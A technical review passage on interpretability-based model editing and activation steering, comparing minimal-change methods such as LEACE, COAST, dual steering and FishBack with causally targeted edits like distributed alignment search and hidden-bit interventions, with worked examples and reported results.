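LocFT-BF is a fairer comparison for KLOD than AlphaEdit is, because both fine-tuning methods train on all 3,000 facts together over several passes. This avoids some of the accumulation that affects AlphaEdit, which makes its edits in successive batches of 100. Against LocFT-BF, KLOD raised specificity from 1.9% to 44.8% and cut the divergence on unrelated prompts by almost nine tenths, even though its penalties apply only to the text of the edits. It lost about 8 points of generalisation, but on Qwen2.5-7B it did better than LocFT-BF on both generalisation (68.1% against 55.2%) and specificity (29.5% against 8.1%). Even with KLOD, more than half of the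 answers that should have stayed the same changed.

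## The case for the smallest change to the activations

Steering affects only the texts that the developer applies it to. In those texts, it can disturb other information in the residual stream, and the argument for a small change is that it disturbs that information less. As with weights, making this argument requires specifying how to measure the change's size and exactly what the change must achieve.

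### The shortest change that satisfies a probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property, such as whether a text is in French. It computes a score wᵀh + b from the activation h, and a logistic probe then converts the score into a probability. To raise the score by s, a change δ must satisfy wᵀδ = s. Only the part of δ that lies along w affects the score, and any part at right angles to w adds length for no benefit. The shortest change is therefore

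δ = s w / ‖w‖².

If w = (3, 4) and s = 5, the smallest change is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Changing only the second entry would require a change of (0, 1.25), which is 25% longer.

The same formula determines how strongly to steer each activation. Suppose the goal is a probability of 0.95, which corresponds to a score of about 2.94. With the same w, an activation that scores −2 needs a change of length 0.99, one that scores 1 needs 0.39, and one that already scores 3 needs none. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at the same strength to all three, so a strength sufficient for the first is more than twice what the second needs and changes the third unnecessarily.

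### Removing a concept from the activations

A developer may want to remove a concept instead of adding one. Removing the direction that one probe uses is often not enough, because a second probe trained on the altered activations may find the concept in another direction. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the smallest average squared change to the activations that prevents any linear probe from detecting the concept.

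Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, restate the theorem behind it. Let z be 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the rest. Linear probes that minimise squared error do no better than a constant guess exactly when every entry of the activation has zero covariance with z. LEACE therefore looks for the affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a fixed vector) that makes these covariances zero and moves the activations least. Let μ be the mean activation, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, and c the vector of their covariances with z, which points along the difference between the two class means. If Σ is invertible, the solution for one concept simplifies to

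x′ = x − c · cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

The ROME update comes from the same calculation. The vector c, which LEACE sends to zero, corresponds to ROME's edited key, and ordinary activations correspond to ordinary keys.

In one example, activations have two entries that both average zero, with variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. Texts with and without the concept differ, on average, only in the first entry. Setting that entry to zero removes the concept with an average squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces the first entry with a copy of the second, with an average squared change of 1. The second entry predicts part of the first, and LEACE can keep that part because it has no linear relationship with the concept.

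Steering methods commonly remove a concept by subtracting the activation's component along the difference between the class means. In this example, the subtraction sets the first entry to zero, so it moves the activations twice as much as necessary. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that this method matches LEACE if the activations have zero mean and equal variance in every direction.

LEACE, which removes a concept, can be extended to switch it. Subtracting twice as much as LEACE does reverses the sign of every covariance between the activations and the concept label z, and this is the smallest affine change that does so. The map works in both directions, so texts without the concept acquire it. MidSteer, a more general method, allows one-way changes from one concept to another and does not assume that every text contains one of the two. In the reported experiments, switching was more reliable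 and had fewer side effects than ordinary steering, in both language models and image generators. Because LEACE and the switching map are affine, a developer can also multiply them into a layer's weight matrix. This turns the steering change into a weight edit that needs no extra computation at run time.

### Why adding the difference of means is optimal

Removing a concept may not produce the desired behaviour. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Representation Surgery* that a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text might produce toxic text more often. They instead want to move the toxic activations to where the harmless ones are and leave the harmless ones unchanged. They prove that if the two groups only need to have the same mean, the smallest affine change in the least-squares sense is to add the difference of the class means to every toxic activation.

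Let D be the change made to a toxic activation, which may vary from one activation to the next. To make the average toxic activation equal the average non-toxic one, D must average m, the difference between the two means. The average of ‖D‖² equals ‖m‖² plus the variance of D, so it is smallest when the variance is zero and every toxic activation receives the same change m. This argument justifies the most common recipe for a steering vector, which had previously rested mostly on experience.

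Matching averages is a weak requirement, though. The shift leaves the spread of the toxic activations and the correlations between their entries as they were, so a non-linear classifier may still tell the groups apart. Singh and colleagues therefore derive a second map that matches the covariances as well. With a single entry, means μ₀ and μ₁, and standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, it is

h′ = μ₁ + (σ₁/σ₀)(h − μ₀).

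Shifting a scalar activation's mean from μ₀ to μ₁ requires an average squared change of at least (μ₁ − μ₀)². Also changing its standard deviation from σ₀ to σ₁ raises this minimum to (μ₁ − μ₀)² + (σ₁ − σ₀)², so matching both requires a larger change than matching the mean alone, unless the standard deviations are already equal.

They tested both maps on short online biographies, from which a classifier predicts each person's profession. The gap in the table measures how much the classifier's rate of recognising the correct profession differs between men and women, averaged over 28 professions. A smaller gap means less gender bias.

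| Method | Gap, BERT | Accuracy, BERT | Gap, Llama-2-7B | Accuracy, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.155 | 79.9% | 0.143 | 78.6% |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 79.7% | 0.133 | 79.5% |
| Matching means | 0.141 | 79.7% | 0.139 | 79.7% |
| Matching means and covariances | 0.093 | 78.5% | 0.085 | 78.3% |

Matching only the means hardly reduced the gap on either model. Matching the covariances as well reduced it by about 40%, with little loss of accuracy. The smaller change worked much better on a third model, GPT-2, where it reduced the gap from 0.168 to 0.094, compared with 0.070 for the larger change. The two maps worked about equally well in a separate test on dialect bias in tweets. The smallest change that satisfies a weak requirement is therefore sometimes sufficient, but a developer cannot use the theorem to determine when.

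In text generation, the larger change reduced toxicity more but also made the text less natural. GPT-2 Large produced toxic continuations 25% of the time without steering, 16% with matched means, and 9% with both means and covariances matched. Perplexity under a larger model, where higher values indicate less natural text, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 and then 30.7. DExperts, an earlier method, reached 2% toxicity at a perplexity of 27.2, but the earlier methods in the comparison needed further training or extra gradient calculations.

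Both maps also require knowing which activations to move. For the biographies, Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network that identified gender correctly 96.8% of the time. For toxicity, they steered an activation only if it was closer to the average toxic activation than to the average harmless one.

### Weighting directions by how much ordinary text uses them

All the measures so far treat steps of the same length as equally disruptive in every direction. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that this is wrong because a model's features, the properties it represents as directions, are not spread evenly, so a step towards a crowded region disturbs many of them at once.

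If f is the direction of some feature other than the target, moving the activation from h to x changes its alignment with that feature by fᵀ(x − h). Averaging the square of this over all the other features gives the quantity they call collateral damage,

(x − h)ᵀ S (x − h),

where S is the average of ffᵀ. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so S has to be estimated indirectly. One candidate source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions. But a good one takes a lot of training for each model and layer, and a simple sum over its directions ignores the fact that some features tend to occur together.

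Nguyen and colleagues instead use the second-moment matrix of ordinary activations, which they estimate from 100,000 tokens of web text at each place where they steer. If an activation is a sum of features, its outer product with itself contains ffᵀ for each feature f, scaled by the square of that feature's strength, plus terms for features that occur together. Averaging these outer products over ordinary text gives a matrix that more heavily penalizes disturbing features that appear often or strongly. ROME applies the same weighting to keys.

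Their method, COAST, keeps the activation's length fixed, since changing it can upset the scale that later layers expect. With all vectors scaled to length 1 and d as the target direction, COAST minimises the collateral damage subject to

‖x‖ = 1 and dᵀx = a,

where a is the desired alignment with the target. In three dimensions, the permitted activations form a circle of latitude on a globe with d at the north pole. If S weights every direction equally, the best choice is to rotate h straight towards d until it reaches that latitude, a method known as Slerp. Otherwise COAST starts from the Slerp point and moves along the latitude to reduce the damage.

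For example, let h = (0.8, 0.6, 0), d = (0, 0, 1) and a = 0.6, and let S = diag(9, 1, 1), so that ordinary text uses the first entry most.

| Choice of x | New activation | Length of change | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slerp | (0.64, 0.48, 0.60) | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Minimum of the weighted objective | (0.73, 0.33, 0.60) | 0.66 | 0.48 |

The weighted minimum is about 5% longer than the Slerp change but causes 21% less damage, because it keeps the first entry closer to its original value.

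Nguyen and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B with COAST and with plain vector addition at many strengths. The correlation between average collateral damage and the model's accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. The measure is therefore a useful warning sign, but a strong correlation would be likely even without the weighting, because stronger steering raises almost any measure of the change's size and also lowers accuracy.

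Comparing COAST with Slerp is a better test of the weighting, since Slerp is the same method with equal weights. The two had nearly the same accuracy. Averaged over steering strengths and benchmarks, COAST scored 65.7% and Slerp 66.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, 60.4% and 60.1% on Llama-3.2-3B, 72.2% and 71.9% on Gemma-2-9B, and both scored 71.4% on Qwen2.5-14B. Each benchmark had only about 100 questions, so differences this small could easily be chance. The two methods also had similar success at steering refusal, the target behaviour.

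COAST gave up to 20 points more accuracy than plain addition at equal efficacy. Most of that advantage probably comes from fixing the activation's length and setting a lower target alignment for activations that express the target feature only weakly, both of which Slerp also does.

The near tie may understate the benefit of the weighting. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their procedure reaches the true minimum in the limit of many tiny steps, but to save time they took only one step from the Slerp point in their experiments. They suggest that Slerp did slightly better in some cases because the step was too large.

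COAST's measure also has the same weakness as ROME's, because it does not take into account how strongly later layers respond to each direction.

### Measuring the change in the model's predictions

At the last layer, a change's effect on the output is easy to calculate. Each token y has an output vector γ_y, and the model gives the token a probability proportional to exp(λᵀγ_y), where λ is the final residual-stream vector. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) look for the λ that brings a probe's score βᵀλ to a chosen level while minimising the KL divergence of the new predictions from the original ones.

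Let φ(λ) be the average of the output vectors, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. The gradient of the divergence with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀), where λ₀ is the original vector. At the constrained minimum this gradient has to be a multiple of β, so

φ(λ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ

for some number t. Ordinary steering adds the probe direction to λ. Dual steering, as Park and colleagues call their method, finds the λ for which the average output vector has moved along β.

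This gives the smallest total change in predictions for a given probe score. But the developer wants the target behaviour to change, and is concerned about changes to unrelated predictions. Suppose that after "He is my" a model gives "father" a probability of 0.40, "mother" 0.10, "uncle" 0.16, "aunt" 0.04 and "friend" 0.30, and the goal is an even split between male and female words. Ideal steering would give "father" and "mother" 0.25 each, "uncle" and "aunt" 0.10 each, and leave "friend" at 0.30.

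Park and colleagues prove that dual steering best preserves the unrelated part of the predictions if two assumptions hold. The first is that the probe's score alone determines the split between male and female. The second is that this split is the same for every pair of words, as with the 4:1 ratio in the example, both at the start and at every vector that reaches the target score. The total divergence then separates into a part for the split, which the target score fixes, and a part for everything else, so minimising the total minimises the unrelated part.

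Real models are unlikely to satisfy either assumption exactly. A model might prefer "father" to "mother" by 4:1 but "uncle" to "aunt" by only 2:1. Park and colleagues call the assumption about the probe stringent, because probes learn from limited data and may be wrong about activations unlike those they were trained on.

Dual steering still did better in the experiments. One test steered Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verbs after the words "to build and" in a sentence about costs to taxpayers. At intermediate strengths, plain addition gave much of the probability to the unrelated word "to", while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". With MetaCLIP-2, which matches images to text, steering from cat to dog by plain addition temporarily made a picture of a cat with a dog the top match. But plain addition also kept the divergence low for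 several concepts when the direction was the difference between average final vectors, though it could still change the ranking of unrelated outputs.

A practical obstacle also arises when the model gives nearly all its probability to "father" and "uncle", because no small change in λ can then move the average output vector towards "mother". Park and colleagues add a small constant to the equations so that a solution always exists. This addition first pushes the model towards less certain predictions.

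Most steering takes place in earlier layers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend the output-based measure to those layers. A small change δ at an intermediate layer moves the final vector by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the layers in between. The resulting divergence is

D ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ,

where H is the covariance of the output vectors under the current predictions. FisherEdit uses the same kind of approximation for weights. If β is a probe at the last layer, q = Jᵀβ gives the effect of each entry of δ on its score. The change that raises the score by s at the lowest cost is

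δ = s G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q).

Setting G to the identity recovers the formula for the shortest change. Where G has no inverse, Wang and colleagues use the pseudoinverse instead.

In the probe example, q = (3, 4) and s = 5. If G = diag(1, 16), the predictions are far more sensitive to the second entry than to the first. The shortest change, δ = (0.6, 0.8), then gives δᵀGδ = 10.6. The formula gives δ = (1.5, 0.125), which is about 50% longer but reduces δᵀGδ to 2.5.

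The possible improvement over the shortest change depends on how much G's eigenvalues vary. If the largest is κ times the smallest, the shortest change gives an objective value at most (1 + κ)²/(4κ) times the minimum. For κ = 16 this limit is about 4.5, and the ratio in the example is 4.2. If q lies along an eigenvector of G, the shortest change is already optimal.

### How much the output-based measure helps

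Wang and colleagues tested FishBack on three changes of verb form: from "run" to "runs", "running" and "ran". They compared it with each alternative only in cases where both methods reached the same probability for the new form. The table shows how many times more each alternative changed unrelated predictions than FishBack did, as a median over cases. For the two larger models, it covers early and middle layers.

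| Alternative to FishBack | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same procedure with plain distance | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Adding the difference of class means | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Best of five rival methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The comparison with plain distance changes only how size is measured, and FishBack does better on all three models. This is stronger evidence for weighting than the COAST results. Individual cases varied widely, however, and on Llama-3-8B plain distance did better in about 30% of them.

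The ratio of 2.45 also describes only a minority of the attempts, because the plain-distance version reached just 23% to 36% of its targets on Qwen3-8B, depending on the layer, against 68% to 75% for FishBack. At the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, FishBack's advantage over plain distance was no longer significant. Wang and colleagues attribute this to G being more even at those layers, which leaves FishBack less room to improve on plain distance.

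On GPT-2 Small, κ is between about 50 million and 100 million, so the saving over plain distance could in theory be very large, but the measured saving was a factor of 1.3. One likely reason is that the experiments did not use the exact formula. The optimal direction can be almost perpendicular to q, so that reaching the target would take impractically long steps. Wang and colleagues therefore fixed the component of each step along q at 0.3 of the step's length on GPT-2 Small and 0.5 on the larger models.

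Long steps are also a problem for the theory, because the formula for D holds only for small changes. A direction that seems to have almost no side effects in a small step may have them in a large one. However, in small artificial models where Wang and colleagues could calculate the true optimum, their direction stayed very close to it even with steps typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the range in which the approximation is guaranteed.

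The experiments also applied H, the measure from the last layer, at earlier layers without converting it through J. On GPT-2 Small, this changed unrelated predictions more than plain distance did at three of the four layers tested. On the two larger models, it was no better than plain distance. H is a correct measure of size at the last layer, but evidently not at earlier layers without the conversion.

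### Poor directions and rare behaviour

These methods all find an efficient way to satisfy a probe, match an average or align with a direction, but none of them checks whether that target represents the intended behaviour.

Weighting can make this problem worse. Suppose that only the first entry of an activation controls politeness. The second tracks length, and polite texts in the probe's training data tended to be long. The probe has weights (3, 4), and we again want to raise its score by 5. The shortest change moves the politeness entry by 0.6. If the measure of size instead weights changes to the first entry 16 times as heavily as changes to the second, the optimal change is about (0.06, 1.21). The score still rises by 5, but the politeness entry moves only about a tenth as far. Nearly all of the increase comes from the length entry, which the probe mistakenly counts toward politeness.

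FishBack is partly protected against this because it calculates q from the effect on the final layer, so an entry with no influence on the final vector gets a weight of zero. But the probe at the final layer can still fail to separate two behaviours that occur together, and FishBack will then steer efficiently toward a mixture of both.

Rare behaviour is harder to protect, because COAST's matrix S is an average over ordinary text. A feature that appears with strength 1 on every token contributes 1 to it. A feature that appears with strength 10 on one token in 10,000 contributes 0.01, so COAST's penalty for disturbing it is 100 times smaller. If a model needs the rare feature to recognise a medical emergency, this low penalty is a serious mistake, and a benchmark of ordinary questions would probably not reveal it.

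FishBack calculates its measure separately for each input, so it doesn't average over texts in this way, but it gives little weight to improbable outputs. If steering raises the probability of a harmful token from 0.0001 to 0.001 and reduces all the others in proportion, the KL divergence is only about 0.0007, but the expected number of harmful tokens in 1,000 would rise from 0.1 to 1. The measure also covers only the next token, although attention layers pass the altered activations on to later positions.

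Nguyen and colleagues allow other choices of S, such as one estimated from text about the task or one that gives extra weight to features the developer wants to protect. These would help with risks the developer already knows about, but they require deciding in advance which behaviours matter. Much of the appeal of the smallest change is that it seems to avoid that decision.

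## The case for changing the internal value that the model uses

An edit can produce the desired probe reading or a new answer without changing anything the model relies on elsewhere. Causally targeted methods therefore first find the value the model uses, then change it. The best argument for this approach is that other outputs that depend on the value then change correctly without further work.

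Suppose one part of an activation holds a value a, and r is the rest of the activation. One later output, y₁ = f₁(a, r), depends on both, and another, y₂ = f₂(r), depends only on r. Replacing a with a′ changes y₁ to f₁(a′, r), which is what the model would have computed if it had arrived at a′ by itself. It leaves y₂ unchanged, however much a′ differs from a. If a model finds the first lady by first recalling the president, replacing the president in that computation should change the first lady too. Minimising disturbance does not guarantee such implied changes.

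*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Using a network similar to an SAE, the researchers found one group of features for Texas and another for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Other interventions also had limited effects. For example, suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital.

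This example was selected from the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that operates alongside the two-step route. Editing the Texas features does not change this shortcut, because it bypasses them.

The general argument has the same weakness. It holds only if *a* can change without *r* changing, every output that should change depends on *a*, and no other output does. Only experiments on the model can establish this.

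### Activation patching

Activation patching, as in the earlier Eiffel Tower and Colosseum example, usually tests one component at a time, so researchers repeat it across the model to locate a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend starting with large parts, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, then moving to smaller ones.

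The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, instead of the Eiffel Tower prompt, would locate the part of the model that represents the language. A component that works the same way for both prompts won't show up, even if the model needs it to answer.

Copying an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether the activation is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the activation is necessary. If a behaviour requires two components together, neither is sufficient alone, but replacing either one stops the behaviour. If either component is sufficient alone, replacing just one has no effect.

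Some models have backup attention heads, which take over when the main ones fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding by McGrath and colleagues (2023) that the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. An edit to the main component could therefore leave much of the old behaviour in place.

### Interchange interventions

Patching can show that an activation matters without showing what it represents. An interchange intervention tests a hypothesis about what it represents. Researchers write a simple program with a named intermediate variable and hypothesize that the activation represents that variable. In both the program and the network, they then replace the value from one run, called the base, with the value from another, called the source. Under the test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), the intervention succeeds if the program and the network then give the same output.

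Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the method with a network that computes "p and q". Its inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and its two neurons are

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q.

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive, and is correct for every input. For a base with p = 0 and q = 1, the answer is false. Copying p from a source where p = 1 should change the answer to true. The table shows the output for two such sources, calculated from the network's weights.

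| What the patch copies | Source with p = 1, q = 1 | Source with p = 1, q = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | −0.26 (false) | 0.08 (true) |
| Both neurons | 0.08 (true) | −0.52 (false) |
| Component along (0.94, 0.34) | 0.08 (true) | 0.08 (true) |

Copying the first neuron fails for one source because that neuron mixes p with q. Copying both neurons also copies q, which gives the wrong answer when the source has a different q. The direction (0.94, 0.34) encodes only p, so copying the component along it gives the right answer in both cases.

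As in the earlier network with three hidden units, a smaller change than the targeted patch gives the same output. The targeted patch has length 1 and the shortest such change has length 0.91, a comparison that Geiger and colleagues don't make. The shortest change raises the stored value of p by only 0.82 and also raises q from 1 to 1.38. If another part of the network used only q, the shortest change would disturb that part, but the targeted patch would not.

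### Distributed alignment search

In a real model nobody knows the right direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it from interchange interventions:

1. Choose a hypothesised variable, a place in the network, and the number of dimensions k that the variable may occupy.
2. Choose many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, calculate what the program would output for the base if the variable had its value from the source.
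3. Run the network on both inputs and replace the base activation h_b with h_b + UUᵀ(h_s − h_b), where h_s is the source activation and the k columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1.
4. Adjust U by gradient descent until the network's outputs match the program's. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Test the result on new pairs. The share of correct outputs is the interchange intervention accuracy.

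The formula in step 3 changes only the part of the activation in the chosen subspace, so the change is never larger in norm than the change from copying the whole activation, and it is usually smaller.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS found directions for the two equality relations with up to 100% accuracy, compared with at most 60% for a search over groups of neurons. They could not break down the direction for one equality relation into the identities of the objects, so the network seems to represent the relation itself.

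The result was different in a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. DAS found a subspace for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", again with 100% accuracy, but this subspace split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. An edit meant to change the entailment would therefore change how the model represents the words, and could affect anything else that depends on them. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the subspace holds only the intended variable. DAS could even manipulate the output of very wide networks with random weights. Patched activations can also differ from natural ones, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with.

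Later work made DAS practical for larger models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied it to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model, and learned the size of the subspace along with its direction. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for finding causal variables, DAS consistently did best, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. DAS had an advantage because it was the only method that learned its features using the hypothesised program. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial further improvements from methods not restricted to linear directions.

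### Changing one attribute without the others

The accuracy score in DAS measures whether the intended change happens, but not whether other behaviour stays the same. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, test both. For example, if they copy the "continent" feature from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris, the model should place Paris in Asia but still say that people in Paris speak French. The overall score is the average of how often the target attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same.

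In Llama-2-7B, DAS directions often changed attributes other than the target. Changing the feature DAS found for a city's continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Huang, Wu and colleagues then added a training penalty for changing other attributes, which raised the overall score on new prompts from 57.3% to 65.6%. SAE features scored 46.8%, and replacing the whole activation scored 39.5%. Larger subspaces generally changed the target attribute more often but preserved the others less well, so a smaller subspace helps only if it still holds enough of the relevant value.

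Even with the penalty, no method could change a city's country without affecting its language, or its latitude without affecting its longitude. The change in language may be partly implied by the edit, since moving a city to another country often changes the language spoken there. A new latitude doesn't imply a new longitude, so the change in longitude is collateral.

The gain from the penalty is evidence that a causal target can be made more specific. But the penalty needs a list of attributes to protect, as the smallest-change methods did when researchers wanted to protect particular features. Researchers who use causal targeting therefore still have to decide which behaviours matter.

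### Editing a hidden bit

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, by Shih, Winnicki and Darve, tests whether a model continues its computation from an edited value. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write the state after each one. Each state has a hidden bit and a visible part with four possible values. The visible part depends only on which moves have occurred, but the hidden bit also depends on their order.

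One version of the task uses the quaternions, a number system in which the order of multiplication matters. The eight states are ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k, where the symbol is the visible part and the sign is the hidden bit. Each move multiplies the state from the left. Starting from 1, the move j followed by i gives ij = k, while i followed by j gives ji = −k. A model that only counts the moves cannot distinguish k from −k. The other version uses the symmetries of a square, which have the same visible parts but a different rule for the hidden bit.

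To find where the model represents the bit, Shih and colleagues averaged the residual stream at layer 12 for each state, at the token where the model has just written the bit. The differences between states with the same visible part and opposite bits gave them a subspace, which they limited to 16 dimensions. The edit is

h′ = h + Π(μ′ − μ),

where μ is the average activation for the current state, μ′ is the average for the state with the opposite bit, and Π keeps only the part of their difference that lies in the subspace. The text written so far doesn't change, so the model's trace still shows the old bit.

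If the model uses the edited value, it should apply the next move to the new state. Suppose the current state is k and the edit changes it to −k. If the next move is i, the original state leads to −j and the edited one to j. After an edit to a 16-dimensional subspace, the model's next bit agreed with the edited state on 80% of items in the quaternion task and 91% in the square task. Edits of the same rank in random directions, or in directions perpendicular to that subspace, gave about 2% agreement. Replacing the entire activation worked no better than the 16-dimensional edit. One dimension was enough for the quaternion task and two for the square task.

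### Testing for a state instead of an answer

The edit might produce agreement by pushing the model towards a particular next bit, without supplying a new state. To test this, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move. From −k, the move i leads to j, which has a positive sign, but the move j leads to −i, so a push towards a positive sign would give the wrong answer for the second move. The model's prediction changed with the move. It matched the result for the actual move more often than the result for the alternative move, by 57 percentage points in the quaternion task and 68 in the square task.

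The activation might also have contained a ready-made next answer, because the prompt lists all the moves in advance. A second control tested this by inserting an activation from a real run that was in the desired state but whose next move led to the opposite bit. The model then followed the current move on 80% of quaternion items and gave the answer from the other run on 20%. In the square task, the figures were 90% and 10%. Together, the two controls make a strong case that the model applies its usual rule to the edited value.

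The explicit trace was essential. Without it, the edit had no reliable effect, either on the original model or on one that Shih and colleagues had trained on the same moves with only the final answers. The hidden bit was perfectly readable at the edited token in all three models, because the token spells it out. A probe would therefore have found the bit in each of them, although only the model trained with the trace used the edited value to compute the next state. The results also held for a second model, Mistral-7B, with agreement of 93% and 94% in the two tasks.

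In the first tests, Shih and colleagues supplied the correct trace up to the edit. They also let the Qwen model write its own trace and kept only the runs that were correct up to that point. In those runs, the next bit agreed with the edited state on 66% of quaternion items, below the 70% threshold set in advance, and on 90% of items in the square task. The final answer followed the edited state 72% of the time in the quaternion task and 85% in the square task. Most edits therefore affected the rest of the computation, though less reliably in the quaternion task.

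They also looked for the route the edited bit takes to the next prediction. In the quaternion task, blocking one attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect, while blocking a similar connection from the visible part of the state made almost no difference. In the square task, the route was more spread out, and blocking four connections removed about 69% of the effect. These results support the idea that an edit can act through specific routes.

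Shih and colleagues report that blocking the quaternion connection left ordinary behaviour intact, and the unedited model still predicted the next bit correctly about 80% of the time. This suggests that the model has another way to obtain the bit, perhaps from the moves in the prompt. The edited value clearly influences the computation, but it may not be the only source the model normally uses.

### Function Vectors on the same task

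Shih and colleagues compared this edit with Function Vectors, a form of steering that Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. A Function Vector is meant to make a model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, without examples in the prompt. Todd and colleagues averaged each attention head's output over prompts with correct examples. They then inserted each average into prompts whose example answers had been shuffled and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. To form the Function Vector, they added together the averages from the heads that raised this probability most.

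These vectors can be very effective. For GPT-J, adding one raised average accuracy on six tasks without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average of the whole residual stream raised it only to 9.5%. Function Vectors are partly causally targeted, because patching selects the heads. But the usual method adds their combined output to the residual stream, without checking that it matches a value the model uses there. (Other methods steer the selected heads directly.)

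For the quaternion task, Shih and colleagues built Function Vectors from the model's own traces and added them at the same layer and token as their targeted edit. The vectors produced the desired next bit on 64.3% of new examples, compared with 80% for the targeted edit. The two interventions look fairly similar when judged only by their output.

The two changes were very different inside the model. The Function Vector's change was 2.19 times as long as the matching targeted edit, and only 5.7% to 13.4% of its squared length lay in the subspace that holds the bit. The cosine similarity between the two changes was 0.254, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Most of the Function Vector's change was therefore unnecessary for writing the new bit directly. The experiment does not rule out that later layers convert this part of the change into the same value, or that it acts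 on another representation of the state.

### Function Vectors on word tasks

The next comparison used ordinary word tasks, where no one knows the exact internal state or the rule for updating it. Qwen2.5-7B had to change verbs from the present to the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt had ten examples, either correct or shuffled. Shih and colleagues intervened on the shuffled version and measured how much more strongly the model favoured the right answer over a wrong one.

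As a reference, they replaced the activation at the last token with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. This produced the right answer on all 64 prompts for each model. The table gives every other intervention's effect as a percentage of this one. Those interventions each act at a single layer, and the last four use changes with the same norm as the full Function Vector.

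| Intervention | Qwen, past tense (%) | Llama, Spanish (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Function Vector, full length | 54.4 | 82.4 |
| Function Vector, natural length | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Difference between correct and shuffled prompts | 61.2 | −10.1 |
| Average of that difference over other prompts | 61.3 | 8.5 |
| Function Vector for the other task | 66.5 | −2.8 |
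| Random direction | 17.5 | −31.6 |

The natural length is the size of the difference between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts. The full Function Vector was 77 times the typical natural length in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. When scaled down to natural length, it had almost no effect. Inserting the correct activation itself at that layer also had almost no effect, so the full vector can't have worked by recreating that activation.

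The test does not rule out a natural task state elsewhere in the model. Shih and colleagues added the Function Vectors at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, but the vectors combine outputs from heads in later layers. In an ordinary run, those heads act only after that point, so there was little reason to expect the natural activation there to contain their output. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the task state may arise later or occupy several token positions.

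Llama responded only to the vector for its own task, while Qwen responded at least as strongly to three other directions as to its own. The Spanish translation vector even made Qwen favour the correct past tense more than the past tense vector did. Shih and colleagues call this a difference in specificity, meaning how much the effect depends on the direction of steering, not how well unrelated behaviour is preserved. They warn against treating it as a general difference between the models, because the task, layer and steering strength also differed.

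Two further experiments suggest that the vectors do not install a task state that the model then uses. In the first, Shih and colleagues added a Function Vector and subtracted it again at a later layer. If the model had already converted the vector into a separate task state, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases they tested, the effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama.

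The second experiment assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then reversed the assignment. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. The effect of steering did not reverse when the assignment did, and part of it stayed with the same label. In the hidden-bit task, by contrast, changing the next move changed the edit's effect as the rule required.

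### Size, targeting and side effects

A targeted intervention can be small. In the quaternion task, the targeted edit was less than half as long as the Function Vector's change and worked more often. A developer who knows where a value is may be able to leave out the parts of an edit that don't help change it.

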